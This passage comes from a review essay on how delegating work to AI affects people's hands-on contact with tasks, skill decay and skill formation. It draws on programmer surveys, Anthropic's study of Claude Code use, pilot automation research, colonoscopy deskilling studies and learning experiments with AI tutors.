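Averaged over all 26 statements, people with at least five years of programming experience gave ratings that were 0.64 points less favourable with AI, compared with 0.10 points for people with less experience. Most of the less experienced group had programmed without AI for two years at most, so they had little to compare it with. A shifting baseline would produce this pattern, but expectations could too. Nine people who had never programmed with AI also answered the survey, and they expected a larger drop in ratings (1.27 points) than users reported (0.48 points).

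This was a small volunteer sample from one American university and several online communities, and the respondents were partly recalling how they used to work. Logs of actual behaviour only partly match their answers. *Evolving with AI* compared logs from October 2022 to October 2024 for 400 users of JetBrains programming software who had taken up the company's AI assistant and 400 who never used it. The number of characters that AI users typed rose by 587 a month on average, compared with 75 for non-users. AI users started the debugger about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning, while non-users started it less and less often.

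AI help therefore did not reduce this kind of hands-on work over those two years. Keen programmers may have been more likely to adopt the assistant, which would explain some of the difference. The period also ended before agents that write and test code on their own became common. Someone who accepts an AI's suggestions while typing is only one step down the scale and may lose little contact with the work, while someone who gives an agent a task and reads the result is further down it.

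*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) is a study of staff at the company that develops the AI model Claude. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, and they described checking the rest, especially when the stakes were high. One person estimated that over 70% of their job was now reviewing and revising code.

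Judging by the transcripts, engineers seem to have had less contact with each task in August 2025 than in February. The average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Fewer messages do not prove less contact, since an engineer may read the code closely without writing to Claude about it, but several interviewees did describe a loss. One explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and that this reading is how a person comes to understand the whole system. Engineers do less of this reading when Claude goes straight to the problem.

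Engineers also asked each other fewer questions. One employee said that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude, although about half of the interviewees reported no change in how their team worked together. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came by less often, but acknowledged that the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Such visits also give senior engineers vicarious contact with the work, because hearing every week what confuses the juniors teaches them where the system is fragile without opening the code.

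Anthropic's staff were assessing their employer's product, and their answers were not anonymous. The agents have improved since August 2025, so these figures probably understate how much Anthropic's engineers delegate now.

### What people would hand over and what they would keep

People do not want to give up all contact with most tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Participants each considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They would hand over the entire task in 15% of the 2,601 answers and none of it in 16%.

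On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), lower for work (1.96) and creative tasks (1.93), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

People who worried that their life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI did the task wanted to keep slightly more of it. After adjustment for other factors, the preference for delegating was about 0.3 points lower on the 0-to-4 scale among people who were "extremely worried" than among those who were "not at all worried". One more point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with a preference 0.47 points higher. There was no detectable difference based on how much the task affected the well-being of people they cared about. So people seem to keep some tasks for what they get out of doing them, which is different from caring how the task turns out.

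Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who would hand over at least part of a task how the AI should do it. In about two thirds of the usable answers, people wanted the AI to help, guide or work alongside them, and in nearly half they wanted it to do the task itself. Some answers included both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work while the person stays involved or has the final say. But only 8.8% of the answers included an explicit request to review, approve or decide anything. The question did not mention approval, so many people may have taken it for granted. Still, most people do not seem to think first of supervising the AI when they imagine handing over a task.

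All of these tasks were hypothetical, and people may choose differently once an agent has booked them the wrong flight.

### Opportunity and orientation at work

Soga and Gaston's 2016 model gives two causes of lost contact, and both have counterparts in delegation. A person loses opportunity when the AI does the task, and loses orientation when they could do the task but no longer want to. Soga and Gaston stress that the two losses need completely different remedies, and the same should be true at work. Giving the assessor ten files a week to decide by herself would restore her opportunity, but it may achieve little if she resents doing them.

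Opportunities for contact with the work can shrink in variety as well as in number. Soga and Gaston cite research from southwest China, where woodland birds disappeared locally and people, especially younger people, then knew less about them. Similarly, a claims assessor could lose her sense of what a normal claim looks like if her firm automates the small, ordinary claims and leaves her the complicated ones, even though she would still handle claims all day. Tomašev and colleagues expect narrowly defined tasks to go to AI agents first, at least in the short term, which makes this kind of loss likely.

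Loss of opportunity and loss of orientation are harder to separate at work than in nature. People who lose interest in a pond do not usually fill it in, but a programmer who dislikes writing tests can hand them to an agent and never see one again, so the lack of orientation removes the opportunity. When an employer automates a task, the opportunity goes first, and staff may still want to do the work. Bainbridge's night-shift operators, who switched their plant back to manual control when no manager was present, were in this position. If the conservation model applies, concern should last longer in people like them than in people who were glad to see the work go.

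METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, accidentally found some behaviour that looks like lost orientation while measuring how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. It collected data from 57 developers, paid them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. In its surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

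These developers had typically contributed to such projects for ten years, so they presumably had both the skill and some interest. Even so, one developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. METR attributes the reluctance mainly to higher expectations of AI, and partly to pay, which had been $150 an hour in its earlier study. The experiment therefore shows that people will pass up paid hands-on work on their own projects when the alternative is much faster, but they may still care about the projects and only dislike doing the work the slow way.

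The same doubt applies to Wheeler and colleagues' survey. People who had already used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of it. Delegating may have weakened their wish to do the task themselves, but the people who liked a task least may also have been the first to try AI on it.

### Where the comparison with nature breaks down

Much delegated work is drudgery. Anthropic's staff said that, on average, 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. Mali and colleagues cite a survey in which 481 programmers most wanted to delegate the activities they enjoyed least, such as writing tests, and were least willing to delegate building new features, which they enjoyed most. If contact with work makes people care about it mainly when they enjoy the work, delegating the dull tasks should reduce their concern only slightly. Their concern might even grow,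 because they would have more time for the parts of the job they value.

However, AI may take over more than the dull parts of work. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 tasks from their own occupations, then used a language model to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. The tasks most exposed to AI, those it could plausibly do or greatly speed up, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom than the less exposed ones. Most of the differences remained when the researchers used only the human ratings, but the one for creativity did not. Exposed tasks also aren't necessarily delegated. Workers who have a choice may keep the ones they enjoy, so the finding is more worrying for people whose employers choose for them.

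Dull work can build familiarity even if nobody loves it. The assessor learned what a normal month looks like by reading hundreds of unremarkable claims. Delegating drudgery should therefore reduce familiarity while leaving concern roughly unchanged.

Another difference is that people can take back a task they have delegated, but they can't bring back a butterfly that has vanished. One Anthropic engineer sometimes does a job by hand that Claude could certainly do, to stay sharp. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they would return if needed. If the second engineer is right, people can reverse their loss of contact with the work, and the loss should level off once its effects start to bother them.

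METR's developers give reason to doubt that people reliably take tasks back. They were able to work without AI, free to do so and paid for it, but many still avoided it. Employees often don't have that choice. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may remain accountable for the outcome but lack the hands-on experience to resolve a critical failure, which is when they would need to take the task back. Contact with the work should level off where people have the opportunity, the wish and the skill to do it themselves, and keep falling as AI improves where they lack any of these. Firms could find out which is happening by recording how often staff take tasks back.

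AI also leads people to do work they never did before, which the extinction of experience does not account for. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Some of it was outside their expertise. Engineers built user interfaces, though they normally work on the parts of a program that users never see, and non-technical employees used Claude Code to fix software bugs.

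Most of this new contact starts low on the scale. When an interface produced by one such engineer surprised designers, the engineer replied, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it." This engineer has worked in the new domain mainly by directing and checking an AI, with little idea of what its usual failures look like. The engineer may well start to care about interfaces after building one, but would still be poorly placed to judge the next.

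Delegation's effect on total contact with the work depends on how one measures contact. A survey of Anthropic's engineers would probably show that their contact had grown if it measured how many kinds of work they deal with, but might well show that it had shrunk if it measured how many hours they spend reading and debugging code themselves.

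## Skills that fade when AI does the work

One of Anthropic's engineers admitted to losing skills but expected them to return if needed. Some evidence supports this. People who return to a skill after years away usually start badly, but they regain their old level faster than they first reached it. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes a researcher who learned to type through five months of daily practice. He tested how fast he could relearn it after 25 years without typing, and again after 50, when he was over 80. Early studies of this kind found that relearning took far fewer attempts than learning had.

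An overseer who takes over from a failed AI may not get several attempts, though. Tatel gives the example of resuscitation, where the quality of the first chest compressions may decide whether the patient survives. In such cases it matters how much skill the overseer has lost before the first attempt.

### How disuse wears a skill down

Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component, such as putting a golf ball or performing a surgical procedure. When people stopped using a skill, their accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month and their speed by 0.06. Over a year, the loss of accuracy adds up to nearly one standard deviation, enough to make a person who started out average less accurate than about five in six people who have just finished training.

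People lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months. Accuracy therefore seems to fade faster, but the comparison is rough because many studies measured only one of the two, and on different tasks. People who are out of practice can also often stay accurate by slowing down. Tatel suspects that the true losses are larger than these averages, since most tests allow several attempts and people relearn as they go.

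Psychologists have two main explanations for why skills fade. One is that the memory of how to do something weakens when it isn't used. The other is that skills learned later interfere with earlier ones. If the second is right, working with an AI could weaken a skill more than disuse alone would, because the person is practising a different way of doing the same job.

Retention should also depend on how well someone learned the skill. In a common account of learning, people first follow the rules with effort, then apply them with few errors, and finally perform almost automatically. A 1992 meta-analysis found that overlearning, which is practice beyond proficiency, had a moderate effect on retention (d = 0.63). A larger review six years later found little sign of this effect, but 87% of its studies lacked the information needed to judge. Tatel doubts that overlearning explains much in practice,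 because few people reach the automatic stage during training. Long-serving professionals presumably reach it in the parts of their job that they repeat every day.

Even occasional use of a skill seems to help preserve it. Accuracy declined more slowly in studies where people had a few chances to perform the skill during the break, even if only because the researchers had already tested them once. People who work with AI seldom stop doing a task altogether, so the monthly averages, which describe something closer to complete disuse, probably overstate the decline for someone who still does a tenth of the work by hand.

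These figures also do not cover judgement, because Tatel and Ackerman left out skills with no physical component, such as deciding an insurance claim or reviewing a contract. An older meta-analysis that Tatel discusses included mental tasks and found larger losses on them (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical tasks (0.75). But its mental tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with deciding whether a storm caused a ceiling to collapse. The figures cannot be used to estimate how many months of approving summaries it would take for an assessor to lose half of her judgement.

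### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer compared pilots' manual skill with the thinking that goes with it. They trained pilots to fly on instruments, then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

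Computers now do much of the flying for airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took the automation away piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flight time.

The pilots' hand flying was mostly sound, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows pilots which control movements to make. While arriving at the airport, they strayed from the assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases without either aid and in 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not significant.

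The pilots did much worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues switched off the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves it on to the next leg of the route. All the pilots had trained thoroughly in navigating without it, but none still practised. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all of them could still operate the older radio equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

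The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the usual warnings. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots triggered a stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar failures.

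The pilots' handling held up better than Bainbridge's account of operators who only monitor would suggest. Her worry about seldom-used knowledge fits them better.

However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that anyone's skills had declined. Navigating with old equipment near an unfamiliar airport may just be harder than holding a speed. The 1971 experiment makes decline the more likely explanation, because it tested people before and after the break and found a similar pattern.

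Some pilots kept their navigation skills better than others. During the simulator sessions, the researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and that their skills fade if they don't. If so, supervising a task could preserve the skill of doing it, provided that the supervisor follows the work. But the researchers measured wandering thoughts and errors on the same day in the simulator. Pilots who were not concentrating that day would make more errors however closely they had followed the computer on their own flights.

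### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor watches it. The doctor still steers the camera and judges each mark, and so delegates only part of the search.

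Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the equipment turned the AI on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

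The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier level (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without the AI. The patients may also have changed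 in ways that age and sex do not capture, and for 37% of them the reason for the examination was unknown. When Budzyń and colleagues grouped the patients by reason, the detection rate still fell in every group, but none of the differences within groups was statistically significant.

A supplementary result makes the confounding look more serious. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. The same gain over the doctors' earlier rate would have brought detection to about 36%. Something seems to have lowered detection on days with and without AI. A heavier workload or a different set of patients could have this effect. Deskilling could too, if the doctors looked less carefully every day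 and the AI made up for only part of it.

The centre that started with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, at 12.1 percentage points. Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually high rate over three months is partly luck and is likely to be followed by a lower one. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It may therefore be premature to conclude from this pattern that the best performers are at the greatest risk, as the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique does in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*.

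*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, classes the evidence that doctors lose unaided skill as a "signal", a label for findings from a single study or from designs open to confounding. That label seems right for the Polish study on its own. The study justifies looking for deskilling elsewhere, but it is a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect.

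### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors kept performing colonoscopies without AI throughout the three months, and the research on disuse gives little reason to expect a skill built over decades to fade that quickly with continued practice. Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues also lean towards an explanation other than forgetting, assuming that people who get used to decision support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite a laboratory study in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks might still search less actively on days without them.

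If they are right, the results of the best-known study of deskilling by AI partly reflect attention and motivation, and would have more to do with how much doctors care than with how skilled they are. But Budzyń and colleagues measured only what the doctors found, and a doctor can search less actively out of habit while still caring a great deal about the patient.

### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, whether or not it could become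 cancer.

The six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they gave it up. The odds ratio comparing after with before was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Three of the six had a lower rate after than before, and three had a higher one. The seven less experienced doctors did not decline significantly either, though their results reflect learning as much as forgetting (see "Skills that are never learned").

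The odds ratio for the experienced doctors adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients. In the last phase, fewer patients were under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, a group in which doctors found polyps about half the time. A rough calculation from the study's detection rates suggests that the change in patients' reasons for coming would lower the overall detection rate by about 0.6 percentage points, around half of the fall from 28.3% to 27.2%.

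*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at one centre in Japan that had AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it throughout. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked the doctors with a running total that rises or falls as results are above or below a standard. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% maintained a higher rate, and the others showed no significant change.

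*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the data come from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors may also have improved for unrelated reasons over the three years, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway (experienced doctors) | Okumura and colleagues, Japan |
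|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 53 |
| Time covered | 3 months before and 3 months after | About 10 months, on average, from the first phase to the last | 3 years |
| Unaided work after the AI arrived | On days with the AI off, mixed with days with it on | Only after the AI had gone | In rooms without AI, mixed with work in rooms that had it |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
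| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before, 27.2% after | Did not decline |

The number of Japanese doctors comes from the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

### Why the studies may disagree

Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A bad habit might persist while doctors keep returning to AI and disappear once they stop for good. The Norwegian study could easily have missed a brief decline, because each experienced doctor did an average of 174 unaided examinations in the last phase. As in the relearning problem Tatel describes, a doctor could search poorly in the first 20 and then recover with little effect on the total.

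But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall. If alternating were enough to cause a fall, theirs should have fallen too. Perhaps the effect wears off after a few months of alternating, or perhaps the Polish fall had more to do with the waiting lists.

Doctors also cannot lose much skill to a tool they barely rely on. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and a few complained about its sound signal. If they mostly went on searching as before, we can learn little from the study about doctors who let the AI guide where they look.

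The choice of outcome could also matter. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and AI mainly helps doctors find small growths. A doctor who had stopped looking for tiny polyps would score worse on the Polish measure but about the same on the Norwegian one. The Polish data are consistent with this, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The fall matters less to patients if it is mostly in small growths, although a doctor who misses them may also be inspecting the bowel less thoroughly.

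An exchange about the Japanese study shows how much this choice can matter. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 without AI and 16 with it. It argues that cancers averaging 20 millimetres across are hard to miss, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not capture. The reply explains the cancers more plausibly, but a stable adenoma detection rate does not prove that every part of a doctor's search has stayed the same.

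The studies also disagree less than they may seem to. Given a starting detection rate of 28.3%, the Norwegian interval for the later rate runs from about 23% to about 31%. That rules out a fall to about 21%, which the main Polish estimate would imply, but not a loss of five percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues designed their study to detect a change of about five points and would probably have missed a smaller one.

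The Polish interval (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps with the Norwegian one (0.76 to 1.12). Any odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 fits both sets of data and would mean a fall of roughly two to five points from the Norwegian starting point. If the studies are treated as independent, a simple test of the difference between their odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07. So the Polish result might exaggerate a real but smaller effect. There might also be no lasting effect, which would fit the Norwegian and Japanese results at least as well.

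### What unaided skill leaves out

All three studies measured how well doctors find growths on their own. That matters when the AI breaks down, or when a patient goes to a clinic that doesn't have it. Overseeing the AI is a different task, in which the doctor has to dismiss marks on harmless tissue and notice growths the AI didn't mark. A doctor could get worse at finding growths that the AI reliably catches and still be good at finding the ones it misses. But the doctor could just as easily get worse at finding the ones it misses, and nobody would make up for that loss. A separate question is whether people who are better at a task are also better at catching an AI's errors in it ("What distance from the work does to checking it").

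Doctors who use these tools also keep far more contact with the work than many overseers do. They hold the instrument, watch the whole video and see every patient. So even if colonoscopy with AI causes little or no loss of skill, that is weak evidence that an assessor who approves claims from summaries will keep her skills. Her position is closer to that of the pilots with the navigation computer, who still knew how to tune the radio but had trouble keeping track of where they were.

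## Skills that are never learned

The assessor who approves storm claims from summaries used to decide them herself. Suppose her successor joined the firm after the AI arrived and has approved thousands of claims without ever deciding one himself. Research on disuse does not cover him, because he never learned the skill in the first place. A refresher course would not be enough, because he would need the full training that his predecessor got by doing the job.

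A skill that never formed is harder to notice than one that has faded. The Polish researchers could compare doctors' results with their earlier ones, but a beginner has no such baseline. His unaided performance may improve every month and still end up well below what it would have been without AI. The only way to find out is to compare him with similar beginners who learned without it. The Norwegian colonoscopy study had no such comparison group, so it cannot show whether its less experienced doctors learned less than they otherwise would have.

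Employers mostly see finished work, which can look competent whoever produced it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that AI companies' usage data has the same limitation, because it covers what people produce with AI but not what they can do alone. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform, which found that after ChatGPT's release, students did better on unsupervised work but worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. The unsupervised work alone would have suggested that the students were improving.

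### What learners get from their mistakes

Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, which lasts after practice ends and carries over to new situations. Making practice easier can improve performance while reducing learning. Recalling something from memory, monitoring one's progress and correcting one's own errors all make practice feel harder, but they often make the learning last longer. These are known as "desirable difficulties", the term Fan uses.

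Suppose a trainee assessor approves a claim for a collapsed ceiling, and a colleague then points out brown rings on the plaster, a sign of a slow leak. The trainee will probably look for rings next time. Another trainee reads an AI's refusal of the same claim, which mentions the rings, and agrees with it. He has been given the same fact, but he did not have to work out which part of the photograph mattered, and he never discovered that he would have missed the rings.

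Difficulty helps only learners who can overcome it. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students. Those who got only prompts to reflect on their work often failed to act on the prompts.

*AI Cosmos* (2026) tested the value of hands-on correction more directly. It randomly assigned 54 people to learn programming with an ordinary AI assistant, an AI teacher that withheld complete solutions, or a system that also withheld them but let learners run and debug their own code. The last group improved most, whether learners started with low or high scores. The result is only suggestive because each group had fewer than 20 people.

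### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In the best-known experiment on skills that go unlearned at work, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but never Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that saw their code and could write the complete solution on request. Everyone could search the web.

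The participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and then toret​rieve records and handle missing ones. Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper itself gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which was not statistically significant, although four people ran out of time on the second task, all of them in the group without AI.

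The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. Some of these errors were typos, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing them meant learning ideas that the quiz then tested. Shen and Tamkin think this explains much of the gap, which is plausible, though they had not planned this analysis. If they are right, AI users missed practice in finding out why code fails, a skill that people need to oversee AI-written code.

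Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
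| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as people who had no AI. Those who used the AI to fix their errors scored worst, even though they took the longest. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores. Time spent therefore seems to matter less than what a person has to work out.

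However, the study randomized only whether participants had the assistant. They chose how to use it, and the largest group that used it in the same way had seven people. Programmers who already understood similar libraries may have needed to ask only conceptual questions, while those who were lost may have had to ask the AI to fix their code. Anthropic acknowledges that comparing these groups does not establish causation.

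The trial measured competence but did not measure concern. Both groups said they enjoyed the tasks, although some of the AI users who left comments said they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention.

### How far the result extends

Shen and Tamkin's study had 52 participants, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The session lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the gap might have closed within a week. That is less likely given one of the trials Fan reviews, in which, among 120 students, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied without it. Shen and Tamkin's participants also had little reason to learn Trio, because they were paid a flat 150 dollars and would not need it for their jobs.

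The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already dated when the study appeared. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, suspects that people would have had fewer problems with a better model. That is a fair objection to the finding about speed, but a weaker one to the finding about learning, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also leaves its user fewer to fix. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents, which require even less from the user.

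Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students who used the agent built better games but understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, apparently because they started with better code.

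With the agent, a teacher or manager also could not have told from the finished games which students knew what they were doing. Nearly all of them did well, whereas with the chatbot, students who knew more about web programming built more accurate games. Balepur and colleagues measured whether students understood one program, not whether they had acquired a lasting skill. Their agent used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

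Goedecke also argues that people who learn less from each task may make up for it by completing more tasks. If AI users learned 75% as much per task, they would have to complete a third more tasks to keep up. The AI group in Shen and Tamkin's study saved two minutes in 25, which would allow only about 9% more. Agents can save far more time, but the argument works only if the extra tasks teach what the earlier ones did not. Someone who never has to fix an error won't learn to fix it by delegating twice as often.

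### A tutor that withholds the answer

The design of the AI can make a large difference. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took a test on similar problems without help.

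Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others had a plain chat interface to GPT-4. A third group used a tutor built on the same model. The tutor's instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, and directed it to give hints but not the answer.

During practice, students without AI scored 28% on average. The plain chat raised this by 14 percentage points and the hint-giving tutor by 36. All students then took a test without AI. Those who had never had AI averaged 32%, and those who had used the plain chat scored about 5 points lower, the 17% relative drop usually quoted. Although the tutor had more than doubled practice scores, students who had used it scored almost the same on the test as those who had never had AI. The estimate rules out a loss as large as the plain chat's, but not a loss of one or two points.

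The plain chat gave correct answers only about half the time, so it might have harmed students by misleading them. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on test problems when the chat often used faulty logic on the matching practice problem. They found no significant sign of this and concluded that students had mainly used the chat as a "crutch", which seems the better explanation. The tutor both gave hints and had the correct solutions, so the comparison cannot show how much each feature contributed.

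The students misjudged their own learning. Those who had used the plain chat did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the test. Learners who do not notice that they have learned less have little reason to practise more.

### AI that replaces practice and AI that adds to it

Some people learn more with AI. Fan describes a trial with 211 students in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The students who gained had mainly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had access to it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) mentions a call centre where staff who had worked with an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before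 using it.

Yao distinguishes AI that substitutes for a learner's practice from AI that complements it, and looks for evidence of both among competitive programmers. Programmers practise and compete on the website Codeforces, where nobody checks whether they use AI. The finals of two major contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics, take place in person and without AI, after qualifying rounds. Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and linked some to the finals.

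Yao could not see who used AI, so the study measures a pattern that AI use would probably leave in practice records. A user would solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick retries after failing.

Among users who had not reached the finals, those who showed more of this pattern after ChatGPT's release improved less. Each additional standard deviation was associated with about 18 fewer rating points gained, equal to around 6% of the average gain. There was no significant association among finalists. Among ICPC finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with slightly better team results, with about 0.16 more problems solved per standard deviation, compared with an average of 4.8 problems solved.

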